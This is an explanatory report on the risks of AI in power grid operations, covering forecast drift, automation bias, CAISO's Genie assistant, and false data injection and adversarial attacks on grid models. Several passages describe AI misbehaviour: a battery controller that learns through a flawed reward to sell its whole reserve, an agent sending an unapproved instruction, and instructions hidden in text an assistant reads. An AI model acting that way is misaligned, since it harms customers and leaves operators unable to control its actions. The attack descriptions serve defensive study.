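Growth in rooftop solar is a common cause. Grid operators usually can't meter the panels directly and see only the demand that remains after the panels have supplied part of it. Suppose a model was trained when an area had 1 GW of panels, and the area now has 3 GW. On a sunny noon with the panels at 70% of their capacity, the model allows for 0.7 GW of solar output when the panels are producing 2.1 GW, so its demand forecast is 1.4 GW too high. Under heavy cloud, with the panels at 10%, the error is only 0.2 GW. Because the error changes with cloud cover, it is easy to mistake for ordinary noise.

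Data centres are a different problem because, as Stewart and colleagues explain, their electricity demand follows their computing work, which depends on users and AI systems and has little to do with the weather or the time of day. A model trained only on the weather, the calendar and past demand lacks the information it needs, and retraining it on more of the same data won't help. ERCOT's separate forecasts for large flexible customers are one response, but they still depend on those customers behaving as they have before.

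The lockdowns of 2020 showed how suddenly drift can happen. Offices, schools and many factories closed within days. A demand model that used only the temperature and the day of the week had no input that distinguished a Monday in lockdown from any earlier Monday. Models that also used recent demand could adjust after a few days, but they would then be slow to adjust to the reopening. Conventional statistical models were as vulnerable as machine learning models, since both assume that the past relationship between their inputs and demand still holds.

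Retraining often and giving recent data more weight helps a model adapt to change, but it also reduces the influence of rare events. If each day counts 2% less than the day after it, data lose half their weight in about 34 days, which lets the model adapt within weeks. A winter storm from a year ago then has a weight of 0.98³⁶⁵, or about 0.0006, so it has almost no effect on the model as the next winter begins. Engineers can deliberately keep extreme days in the training data, but data from an old storm show how customers behaved with the heating, solar panels and data centres of that time, which may have changed since.

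### When training rewards the wrong thing

Training improves whatever score the engineers choose, and that score can leave out things that matter to control-room operators. For example, average error treats a demand forecast that is 1,000 MW too high as just as bad as one that is 1,000 MW too low. Forecasting too high usually wastes money, while forecasting too low may use up the reserve.

Engineers can build this difference into the score. If each megawatt of shortage costs *a* and each megawatt of surplus costs *b*, the best forecast is the level that demand will stay below with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). If shortages cost four times as much as surpluses, demand should stay below the forecast 80% of the time. Forecasts of wind and solar output should err on the low side instead, because the dangerous mistake is to expect too much.

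ERCOT switched to more cautious wind and solar forecasts by hand during Winter Storm Elliott. Its meteorologists had warned that the usual forecasts, which aim for the middle of the likely range, might be too high. Forecasts that allowed for icing were only slightly lower, so ERCOT chose the more cautious 80th percentile forecasts. The cautious wind forecast was too low, but the usual one would have been slightly too high during the evening peak on 22 December. Because of cloud, even the cautious solar forecast was too high that day, though it was closer than the usual one.

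The same problem is more serious in a program that acts. For example, a battery controller might learn by reinforcement to maximise its income. In the evening it can sell its last 50 megawatt-hours (MWh) at the peak price, or keep them as a reserve and sell them later for $30 less per MWh, which costs it $1,500. On one evening in 500, say, a plant fails and customers lose power unless the battery can help. Each MWh they go without costs them $20,000, so the reserve saves them $1 million on such an evening, or $2,000 averaged over all evenings. The reserve is therefore worth keeping, but a controller that earns nothing for providing it will learn to sell everything.

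Adding the missing $1 million to the reward may not be enough. If the controller trains on one year of history, there is a 48% chance that the year contains no such evening (0.998³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.48). In that case, it would still learn to sell everything. An engineer watching the controller couldn't tell whether the objective was wrong or the training data were too short.

### Neural networks that imitate optimal power flow

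A conventional solver for optimal power flow checks its answer against the grid's limits. A neural network that imitates the solver is usually trained to minimize its average error, which doesn't guarantee that each answer stays within those limits.

The cheapest way to run a grid often loads some line to its limit, because cheap power has to cross that line to reach customers. The correct answer then leaves no room for error, so if the model's errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, about half of its answers will overload the line. Most of these overloads may be tiny, but a low average can include a few large errors. If 9,990 of 10,000 test cases have an error of 2 MW and the other ten have an error of 150 MW, the average is only 2.1 MW. That average looks excellent for a line rated at 1,000 MW, even though ten answers might overload the line by 15%.

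A near-optimal cost, such as the one reported for GENCO, also doesn't prove on its own that a solution respects every limit, because ignoring a limit tends to lower the cost.

Grid models can also fail because the power flow equations can have more than one solution. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (Ergür, Lindberg and Miller, 2026) studies networks with many solutions, only some of which are stable. The simplest example is a single line without losses, where the power sent is proportional to the sine of the angle between the voltages at its ends. The line sends half its maximum power at either 30° or 150°, but only the smaller angle is stable. A neural network trained to minimise squared error on an equal mix of the two would learn their average, 90°. At that angle the line carries its maximum, twice the power required. Solvers normally find the stable solution,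 so this mix is unlikely, but similar cases are harder to spot in the data for a large network.

#### Searching for the worst case

Testing more examples can miss the worst error, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. Verification instead analyzes the trained network mathematically to search a whole range of inputs for the largest violation.

This is possible because many neural networks are built from simple pieces. Each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Once the neurons that output zero are known, the whole network is a linear formula, and its largest value within given limits is easy to find.

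A network with one neuron is enough to show the method. Suppose that a town can import cheap power over a line rated at 100 MW, and that a local plant must supply anything above that. The correct flow on the line equals the town's demand *d* up to 100 MW and stays at 100 MW afterwards. Training has produced a network that is slightly wrong:

flow = *d* − 0.9 × max(0, *d* − 104)

On test data with demand spread evenly between 50 and 110 MW, the average error is about 0.6 MW and the largest is 4.6 MW. Verification looks at the full range the town might need, say 50 to 150 MW, and takes the neuron's two states in turn:

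- With the neuron at zero, demand is at most 104 MW and the flow equals demand. The worst violation is 4 MW.
- With the neuron active, the formula becomes 0.1*d* + 93.6. It is highest at a demand of 150 MW, where the flow is 108.6 MW and the violation 8.6 MW.

The worst case is therefore 8.6 MW, nearly twice the value found in testing, and it occurs at the edge of the range, where there were no test data.

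A network with 50 neurons has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of states, more than a thousand trillion. To avoid checking each one, solvers calculate an upper bound on the violation for a large group of combinations and discard the group if the bound is below a violation they have already found. This works well for small networks but can become very slow for large ones.

The guarantee holds only for the range of inputs and the grid model that engineers specified. If demand in the example reached 200 MW, the violation would grow to 13.6 MW. If the verification assumed that a line was in use and the line was out of service, the guarantee wouldn't apply. Voltage limits are also harder to verify than line limits in the simplified linear model, because the exact equations for voltage are nonlinear. A utility can still run a conventional check on each answer before using it, though this gives up some of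 the speed.

### Controllers that have only known a simulator

A reinforcement learning program can become very good at controlling a simulated grid that differs from the real one. Ergür and colleagues write that the obstacles to using such programs in practice include safety limits, the large amount of experience that training requires, and the need to cope with rare but critical failures.

A voltage controller shows how a small difference can matter. In the simulator, each unit of correction changes the voltage by exactly one unit, so the program learns to remove a deviation in a single step. On the real grid, the effect of one unit is *g*. After each step, the deviation is multiplied by (1 − *g*):

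- With *g* = 1, as in the simulator, the deviation disappears at once.
- With *g* = 2, it changes sign at every step and never shrinks.
- With *g* = 2.5, it grows by half each time. A deviation of 1% becomes −1.5%, then 2.25%, and exceeds 5% after four steps.

Such a change in *g* is physically plausible. When a major line fails, the network around the controller becomes weaker, so its voltage responds more strongly to the same correction. Despite its perfect record in the simulator, the controller would then make the voltage swing when the grid was already in trouble.

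Training on many different simulated grids helps. If *g* varies between 0.5 and 3, a program can learn to correct only half the deviation at each step, which is stable throughout that range. However, this makes control slower in some conditions. At *g* = 0.5, the deviation shrinks by only a quarter per step. The program also remains untested for values of *g* left out of the simulations. An ordinary controller with a badly chosen setting would fail in the same way, but engineers can calculate its safe range from a short formula. It is much harder to calculate the safe range of a neural network with thousands of internal numbers.

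Ergür and colleagues note that current research therefore concentrates on programs with built-in limits and on combining them with conventional optimisation. A good score in a simulator is a reason to test a program further. To help show how it would perform on a real grid, the test should include line failures, demand patterns and faulty measurements that were absent from its training.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

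Some models are meant to detect danger, for instance by classifying grid states as secure or insecure. A state is insecure if losing a single component would push the grid past its limits. Dangerous states are rare on a well-run grid, which makes even a very good detector hard to use.

Say that 10 of 10,000 states are insecure. A detector catches 99% of the insecure ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

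- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- Share of alarms that are right: 9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

So about ten out of eleven alarms are false, even though the detector is right about 99% of all states. A program that labeled every state "secure" would be right about 99.9% of them, but it would be useless because it would miss every insecure one. Accuracy is a poor measure here, as average error is for a storm forecast, because the rare cases that matter most barely affect it.

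If the detector ran every five minutes, it would take about 35 days to check 10,000 states. Control room staff would get roughly three alarms a day, with a true one only every three or four days, and they might well start to ignore them. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms correct. For more than 90% to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to around 0.01%, which may be impossible without missing more real cases.

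It is also hard to verify that the detector catches 99% of insecure states. A detector that catches only 74% would still find all ten insecure states in a test about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99%, engineers would need to test it on 299 insecure states without a miss. At a rate of 10 in 10,000, collecting that many would take almost three years, and the grid would have to stay the same throughout.

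### Why simulated data only partly help

Much grid research relies on simulated data because a simulator can produce 299 insecure states in an afternoon. But the results are only as good as the assumptions about how often dangerous states occur and what they look like.

Frequency is the easier one to correct. Engineers often train a detector on equal numbers of secure and insecure states so that it sees enough of both. Its probabilities are then correct for a grid where half of all states are insecure. If only 1 state in 1,000 is insecure on the real grid, a state that the detector rates as 99% likely to be insecure has odds of 99 to 999 of being insecure, or a probability of about 9%. The correction is simple arithmetic, but it requires a good estimate of the real frequency, which may not exist for very rare events.

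Dangerous states are harder to simulate accurately, because a simulator contains only the failures its designers included. During the Iberian blackout, some generators disconnected in breach of the rules. A simulator in which every plant follows the rules would have represented that grid as safer than it was, and a detector trained on its output would have learned the same mistake.

Failures with a common cause are especially easy to underestimate. If two gas plants each fail on 5% of very cold days and the failures are unrelated, both fail on 0.25% of those days. If they always fail together because the same pipeline loses pressure, both fail on 5% of those days, which is 20 times as often. Each plant's own records would look the same in both cases.

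PJM's extreme planning case for the winter of 2022–23, as FERC and NERC describe it, allowed for 28.8 GW of unavailable generation: 16.5 GW for generator outages, 6.2 GW for the largest single failure, and 6.1 GW for a lack of wind and sun. On the morning of 24 December 2022, about 57 GW was unavailable, roughly twice as much. PJM also first estimated that its emergency measures had cut demand by 7,400 MW, but later found that the true figure was about 3,500 MW. If a model had been trained on thousands of winter mornings simulated from the planning figures, hardly any of them would have resembled 24 December.

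## What happens when operators rely on AI, and when many automated systems act at once?

Most AI systems on the grid advise people, so a wrong output usually does harm only if someone accepts it. This makes control-room operators an important safeguard, but people who work with a reliable machine tend to check it less, and over time they can lose the knowledge they need to check it well. Systems that act without human approval pose a different risk, because controllers that each work properly can still disturb the grid when they act at once.

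### Why people miss the errors of a reliable machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It can cause omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the system despite evidence against it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Some of the students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users noticed the event only 59% of the time, against 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong. Students are not trained operators, but Mosier and colleagues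 had found similar errors among professional pilots a year earlier.

A more accurate tool can therefore make the final result worse. If a fraction *e* of outputs is wrong and people catch a fraction *c* of the errors, the share that gets through is *e* × (1 − *c*). Suppose that 4% of maintenance plans contain a mistake and staff catch 80% of the mistakes, so that 0.8% of plans go ahead with one. A new tool reduces the mistakes to 2%, but staff trust it and catch only 40%. Now 1.2% of plans go ahead with a mistake. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a control room.)

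Reliance on automation also affects skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. After years of using the autopilot, the pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same is true of grid work, operators who rely on AI may still remember how to switch a line but become slower at working out which one to switch.

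In a more recent example from medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

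Operators also need situational awareness, which means knowing what state the grid is in and what is likely to happen next. They gain much of this knowledge by adjusting the grid themselves. If a program makes the adjustments and then fails, they have to work out what is happening, and they may have only minutes to do it.

None of these experiments involved grid operators, so the size of the effect in a control room is unknown. Stewart and colleagues still warn that the growing use of AI could condition people not to understand the system on which the AI depends. New York State has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. By contrast, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an advantage that utilities need less AI expertise of their own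 to use ready-made models. Needing less expertise makes the models cheaper to adopt, but it also leaves fewer people at the utility who can tell when a model is wrong.

### The alarms that failed in 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The software that failed was a conventional alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout described in detail how people relied on that program.

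The program stopped working at about 14:14 because of a programming fault, and the control-room operators received no warning that it had. They were used to hearing an alarm whenever something important changed, so they took the silence to mean that nothing had. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines carrying less than their rated loads sagged into trees and disconnected, and the operators received no alarm for any of them.

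FirstEnergy's operators did receive other warnings. A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and other grid operators and power plants called later. The operators gave these calls too little weight because their own screens showed no trouble. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew by 14:54 that two servers had failed. They restarted the servers but didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working again, which they weren't. At about 15:42, the operators realised that something was wrong with the alarms. At 16:05 another major line disconnected, and within minutes the failure had spread far beyond Ohio.

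The regional grid operator, MISO, should have been a second check, but its state estimator was also out of service for most of the afternoon. An engineer had switched off its automatic runs to fix a data problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

According to the task force, FirstEnergy could probably have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting about 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the line failed at 16:05. The operators had the authority to do this and, for most of the afternoon, enough time, but they had no reason to think it was necessary.

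A machine learning model could fail in a way that is even harder to notice. When the alarm program failed, it stopped producing alarms, and a simple watchdog program could have detected this by sending a test alarm every minute. A model whose data no longer match the grid keeps producing normal-looking output, so it would pass a test that checks only whether it is running.

### How operators and models reach a conclusion

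A November 2024 NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations points to a mismatch between human and machine reasoning. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) uses a psychological theory called recognition-primed decision-making to explain how experienced operators decide. An operator who sees an alarm looks for a similar past case, thinks of the action that worked then, runs a study to check whether it would work now, and gives the instruction. The operator considers one plausible action at a time and has a causal explanation for why it should work. For example, a line is overloaded because a plant is out, so raising output on the other side will relieve it.

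A neural network doesn't explain its outputs, and the patterns it learns from its training data may not correspond to anything an engineer would recognise. Methods such as SHAP can help by estimating how much each input contributed to an output. But an operator who learns that the voltage at substation 14 contributed 30% still doesn't know why the voltage matters or whether the relationship holds after a line has failed.

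When operators disagree with a model, it may have found a pattern that no person could see, or it may have made a kind of mistake that people don't make. If its explanation doesn't help them tell which, they have to rely on its past record, and good performance on ordinary days is weak evidence of how it will perform on an unusual one. They can run a conventional study of the recommended action, but they may not have time.

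### Language models as assistants

A language model may only seem to reduce this mismatch by giving its reasons in ordinary sentences. The model generates those sentences too, and they can sound convincing without describing how it arrived at its answer.

#### The California system

The best-documented case is an assistant called Genie at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO). It deals with outages, which here means equipment that is out of service, usually for planned maintenance, rather than customers without power. Staff must check each outage request to make sure that, for example, two lines that back each other up won't be out on the same day.

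*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that in the area of the western United States that CAISO monitors for reliability, more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages arrive every day, and around 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing the requests takes about 40 hours of staff time a day.

Genie divides the work among several AI agents. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes one that picks out important terms from free-form notes, one that finds similar past outages, and others that write nightly summaries. Staff can also ask the system questions, which it answers using retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches the records and operating procedures for relevant passages, and the language model writes an answer based on them, with references. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan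 write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that this reduces "hallucinations", or false statements that a language model makes up. It can't prevent them all, because the search may return an outdated procedure or the model may misread the right one.

In July 2025, CAISO's staff were testing the agents one at a time. A year later, Khuhro, a senior vice president at Open Access Technology International, the company that built Genie, said the system was live in production and could analyse more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night. All three sources describe the system as advisory only. None reports how often Genie missed problems or gave false warnings.

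#### The eGridGPT proposal

eGridGPT, from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies), would go further into live operation. Choi and colleagues propose to combine a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that live measurements keep up to date. The language model would pass the operator's request to other software, the digital twin would test possible actions, and a display would change to show what was relevant to the answer.

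Kroposki illustrates this with a related tool for storms, when a control room can receive 1,000 alarms an hour. The operator asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. It searches the alarm database and the operating instructions, explains what may be happening, and suggests actions, to which the operator can answer yes or no. In the example, it proposes restarting a data link, rerunning a power flow calculation and changing the output of power plants.

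These three proposals look alike on the screen, but their consequences differ greatly. An unnecessary calculation wastes a few seconds, but changing a plant's output unnecessarily can make an emergency worse. Kroposki reasonably identifies emergencies as the time when operators most need assistance, though emergencies also have the fewest past examples, the least reliable measurements and the least time to check a recommendation.

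#### What tests have found

In *Enhancing LLMs for Power System Simulations*, first released in November 2024, Jia, Cui and Hug tested language models on 69 tasks. Each task was a plain-English request, and the model had to write code to run the right calculation in one of two specialist programs. On the complex tasks, the general-purpose models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, succeeded less than 30% of the time. The researchers then built a system that could look up the programs' manuals and correct its code after an error message. It succeeded on 93% of tasks with one program and 97% with the other.

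Newer models would very probably do better without this help. But the gap shows that an assistant's reliability depends heavily on the software around the language model, so a utility can't judge a product by its model alone. Similarly, the paper on Argonne's *GridMind* agents reports correct solutions with every language model tested, because conventional solvers did the calculations. These tests used standard research networks, with cleaner data than a utility would have.

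Even a low failure rate can matter when an agent works through many steps. If each step fails 3% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step task contains at least one failure about 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). Checks between steps can catch only the failures that produce a visible error.

Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described such failures at a 2026 engineering conference, according to Khuhro. Language models can write code and have considerable general knowledge of power systems, but they may invent data types that don't exist in the standard grid vocabulary, or ignore an instruction and write a database query in the wrong language. These errors are fairly harmless, since the database will probably reject the query. Old data, which Anderson also warned about, is a more serious problem because an answer based on the morning's grid can look entirely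 correct in the afternoon, even if the grid has changed.

An assistant can go wrong in three ways that call for different checks:

- **A false statement.** The assistant writes that a procedure allows a line to be out of service when it doesn't. Staff can catch this if they open the procedure, which is why references are useful, but only to people who follow them.
- **A wrong calculation.** The assistant runs a real solver on the wrong case, perhaps with a line in service that is actually out. The result is an accurate answer to the wrong question, and the solver's good reputation makes people more likely to believe it. Catching it requires a look at the inputs or a separate calculation.
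- **An unauthorised action.** An agent with access to other software sends an instruction that nobody approved, for example because it treats a request to *study* a change as a request to make it. Checking the answer afterwards comes too late. Only limits on what the agent can reach will prevent it.

An attacker can cause any of the three by hiding instructions in text that the assistant reads, but all three can also happen without an attacker.

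### When many controllers respond to the same signal

The risks described so far arise when people trust a single system that is wrong. Automated controllers can also cause problems when each one has accurate information about the grid but doesn't account for the others.

Suppose several controllers see the same voltage deviation, and each is set to correct 40% of it at every step. If *n* of them act at the same moment, each step multiplies the deviation by (1 − 0.4*n*). Together they can overshoot just as a single controller does when the real grid responds more strongly than its simulator did:

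| Controllers | Deviation after one step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | It shrinks steadily |
| 2 | 20% | It shrinks quickly |
| 3 | −20% | It overshoots, then shrinks |
| 5 | −100% | It swings back and forth without shrinking |
| 6 | −140% | The swings grow |

Every controller in the table would pass a test if tested alone. The sixth is identical to the first, and whoever installs it may not know about the other five. Delay makes the problem worse, because controllers that act on old readings keep correcting for a deviation after it has ended.

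Engineers found a problem of this kind in Germany's solar systems by calculation, before it caused a blackout. Technical rules had required small solar systems to disconnect if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. This made sense when there were few of them, since a high frequency means too much supply. But as their numbers grew, a brief rise to 50.2 Hz could have disconnected many gigawatts at once, while continental Europe held only about 3 GW of fast reserve for sudden losses. The surplus would have become a severe shortage. From 2012, Germany required the owners of more than 300,000 systems to have the settings changed.

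In California, an error shared by many devices disconnected solar plants on 16 August 2016. A wildfire caused short circuits on high-voltage lines, and nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped. NERC's investigation attributed about 700 MW of this loss to a measurement error in inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. When the voltage was momentarily distorted, the inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz, although the real frequency stayed close to 60 Hz. Hundreds of them made the same error within a fraction of a second because they calculated frequency in a similar way.

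None of this equipment was AI, but learned controllers could behave similarly. If many batteries run the same vendor's model, an unusual reading can make them all respond wrongly at the same time. The N-1 rule, which protects the grid against the loss of one large component, doesn't cover a hundred small ones failing together.

Scheduling software can cause a slower version of the problem. RAND, a research organisation, modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that software that moves electricity use to cheaper hours improved energy reserves and prevented sharp changes in demand. This benefit depends on spreading the demand out. If 200,000 electric cars wait for the same cheap hour and then charge at 7 kW each, they add 1,400 MW of demand within moments. Each car's software may have predicted the price correctly from past data, but those data don't include the effect of all the other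 cars following the same prediction. Random delays would spread out the start times, if the software's designers knew to add them.

### RAND's simulations of mixed adoption

RAND also reported that a simulated grid performed worse as more of its operators gained AI capabilities. The claim comes from *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed. The paper is less alarming than RAND's summary for general readers suggests.

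The model is a game between companies. Some run power plants and choose how much to generate. Others, called load aggregators, choose how much electricity their customers will use. At each step, the program picks one company at random and lets it change its choice, unless a simulated communications fault has cut it off. The score for the whole grid is

benefits of consumption − cost of generation − λ × |demand + losses − generation|,

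where λ is a large number that makes any mismatch between supply and demand very costly. A company chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)), where *u*(*a*) is its own payoff and *T* controls how strongly it favours the best option. It therefore usually makes a good choice but occasionally makes a bad one.

To represent AI, Tapia and colleagues gave some simulated companies one of four advantages: a wider range of options, more frequent turns, fewer communications faults, or a stronger preference for the best option. They varied the number of AI-enabled companies from one to about a dozen of each type and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each combination. That comes to about 1,400 simulations, although RAND's summary gives the number as "thousands".

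Only the wider range of options caused a decline. Companies without AI could consider only actions close to their current one, while those with AI could choose any. When a few companies had AI, the average final score was around −15,000, close to the best possible score of about zero. As more companies gained AI, more of the simulations fell to around −4.5 million and stayed there. The score has no physical unit, so the drop can't be converted to megawatts or hours without power. The paper also doesn't report what share of the simulations fell, and it is inconsistent about whether the decline starts at six AI-enabled companies of each type or above six.

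The cause is the size of the mistakes. A company without AI can change its output only a little at a time, so the next company can compensate for a bad choice, but a company with AI can change its output by any amount. If it wrongly cuts 100 MW and the others can adjust by only 5 MW per turn, they need 20 turns to compensate, and someone may make another mistake before then.

So the result depends on an odd picture of AI. The AI-enabled companies in this part of the study have more ways to go wrong but are no better at avoiding bad choices, and they run no learned model. When Tapia and colleagues made AI-enabled companies more likely to choose the best option, the grid did not decline. In the original version of the game, by other researchers, every company has the full range of options, and some simulations also fell to the low score. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce that earlier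 work. Their model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, and because only one company moves at a time, it can't show the synchronised responses described above.

RAND's summary says the decline occurred because operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the model doesn't represent understanding or confusion. The working paper recommends human oversight, or keeping AI out of critical positions, but the simulations contain no human who approves AI decisions. They do support limiting how far any automated system can change its output in one move. However, when every company could make only small moves, the final score was about −970,000, much worse than when a few companies were unrestricted.

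### Is human approval still a real check?

Human approval works as a check only if the person has time to examine the decision and a way to tell if it is wrong. Fast decisions don't allow that time. During the Iberian blackout, less than half a minute passed between the first large loss of generation and the point when the collapse could no longer be stopped. An approval step would either delay a correct response until it was useless or lead people to approve decisions without checking them.

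Operators lose checking time more gradually when they have many decisions to review. CAISO's 40 hours of review for roughly 700 requests comes to about three and a half minutes each. Genie analyses a request in about a second. Staff would need more than eight hours to confirm 500 analyses at one minute each, so much of the time saving depends on not checking most of them closely. Staff will probably concentrate on the requests that Genie flags, so the flags also affect which mistakes staff have a chance to find.

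This weakens the argument that people will catch whatever the AI misses. At the 2026 conference, someone asked how to test for critical events that a model fails to report. According to Khuhro's summary, part of the answer was to compare models with classical methods, which would help. Another part was that keeping humans in the loop provides "a second line of defense". But when a model misses an event, people have no warning to examine, and in that situation the students with a computer aid did much worse than those without one.

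The way a utility measures success can weaken the check further. According to Latitude Media, the first measure CAISO planned to use was how long staff spend reviewing outages. A shorter review could mean that Genie finds the relevant documents faster, or that people have stopped reading them. A high approval rate is just as ambiguous, because someone who carefully checks an excellent tool will approve nearly as much as someone who accepts everything, until the tool makes a serious mistake.

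## How can an attacker deceive a model that is already running?

The failures described so far can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can cause similar errors on purpose by changing a grid model's inputs without altering the model. When the target is a learned model, researchers call this an evasion attack, as opposed to a poisoning attack, which corrupts the model or its training data.

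The best understood version involves no machine learning. It falsifies the meter readings that go into state estimation.

### False readings that agree with each other

In its simplified linear form, state estimation assumes that

z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state of the grid and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H converts any state into the readings that perfect meters would give. It depends on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties. The software finds the state x̂ that fits the readings best, then calculates the residual z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that this state can't explain. If the residual is too large, the software raises an alarm.

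Suppose two equally accurate meters on the same line read 100 MW and 102 MW. The best estimate is 101 MW, 1 MW from each reading. If an attacker adds 20 MW to the first meter, the readings become 120 and 102 MW and the estimate moves to 111 MW. Each reading is now 9 MW from the estimate, which is suspicious. If the attacker adds 20 MW to both meters, the readings become 120 and 122 MW and the estimate moves to 121 MW. Each reading is again only 1 MW away, so there is no alarm, although the estimate is 20 MW too high.

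Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on any network that the linear equation describes. The attacker picks an error c for the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. This is exactly how the readings would have changed if the state had really moved by c, so the estimator returns x̂ + c. The new residual is

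(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as before. Control-room operators then see a grid that could exist but doesn't. Engineers already had methods for finding several bad readings at once, but all of them relied on the residual to reveal that something was wrong. This is reasonable for broken meters, which have no reason to agree with each other.

On a real network, a false reading also has to fit the readings around it. Suppose 100 MW flow into a substation, 60 MW leave on another line and local customers use 40 MW. An attacker who raises the incoming reading to 120 MW must also add 20 MW to the reading for the outgoing line or for customer demand. Changing the outgoing reading creates the same problem at the next substation, but the false readings can often be confined to one part of the network. In simulations of a standard test network with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, Liu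 and colleagues could usually put a chosen error into one state variable by changing only 10 meters.

They also found that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct undetectable false readings, where m is the number of meters in the network and n is the number of unknown state variables. In the two-meter example, m − n is 1, so an attacker needs both meters. An attacker who controls fewer meters may still succeed, depending on which ones they are.

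### What the attacker needs to know and control

The attack is hard to carry out for two reasons. The attacker must know H, which is normally available only in control centres and changes whenever a line fails or goes out for maintenance. The attacker must also change the readings, either on their way to the estimator or at the meters, many of which are in protected substations.

Even then, the attack may fail on a real grid. The proof uses linear equations, but real power flows are nonlinear, and Liu and colleagues warn that this may limit the attack's effect on large networks. They add that the harm depends on how people and software use the false estimate, and that experienced operators may notice something odd.

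Local distribution networks can be easier targets because they have few meters. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated a local network with 26 solar plants. For most customers, the network's estimator had only demand forecasts, which were typically off by 30%, so it relied heavily on readings from the solar plants. Those readings travelled through the cloud services of equipment makers or of companies that manage many plants together.

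In the two-meter example, half of any false addition to one meter shows up in that meter's residual. In Xia's network, typically only about 1% of a false addition to a solar plant's power reading showed up in its residual. An attacker who controls such readings can therefore change the estimate a lot while barely changing the residuals.

Xia then tested an automatic check that used this estimate. The check handled requests to raise the output of solar plants that the operator had limited, and it had to predict whether each increase would push the voltage too high. Under attack, it approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even though it also ran the standard tests for bad data. The simulated attacker had great advantages, including control of all the solar plants' readings and full knowledge of the operator's model. The test also used only requests that would put the voltage near its limit, so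 the 95% doesn't apply to ordinary requests.

### How small changes mislead a learned model

A demand forecast is in one respect easier to attack than state estimation, because the temperature readings it uses don't have to satisfy network equations. An attacker can therefore change them more freely, as long as the weather still looks plausible.

Suppose a forecast uses 100 temperature readings from different places and hours, and a 1 °C rise in any one of them raises or lowers the forecast by 5 MW, depending on the reading. If every reading has a random error of 0.5 °C, most of the effects cancel and the forecast is typically off by about 25 MW. An attacker can also change each reading by 0.5 °C, so that each false reading looks no worse than an ordinary error, but always in the direction that lowers the forecast. The effects then add up, and the forecast falls by 100 × 5 × 0.5 = 250 MW.

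To do this, the attacker has to know whether to raise or lower each input. They can work this out from the model's gradient, a list of how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. A neural network's gradient changes as its inputs change, so attackers usually take several small steps and recalculate it after each one.

How they obtain the gradient depends on their access:

- In a white-box attack, they have a copy of the model and can calculate the gradient directly, with the same mathematics that engineers use in training.
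- In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. They can estimate the gradient by moving one input slightly up and then slightly down and comparing the results. With 100 inputs, that takes 200 queries for each step.
- In a grey-box attack, they know part of the system. They might train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute and hope that the same false inputs also deceive the real model.

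### Tests on forecasts

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) provides the most direct link between a false forecast and lost power, using a simulation of recovery after a blackout. The researchers divided a standard test network into four microgrids, which are sections that can run on their own. Software used neural network forecasts of customers' demand to plan the order in which to reconnect them. The attacker changed a few of the weather values from the previous 72 hours used in the forecasts, and the researchers then tested the resulting plan against the true demand.

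In three of the four microgrids, altering four to eight values was enough to make a stage of the restoration fail. In the worst case, four altered values left 81% of a microgrid's demand without power. A standard attack that altered 72 values caused failures in only two microgrids, so which values were altered mattered more than how many.

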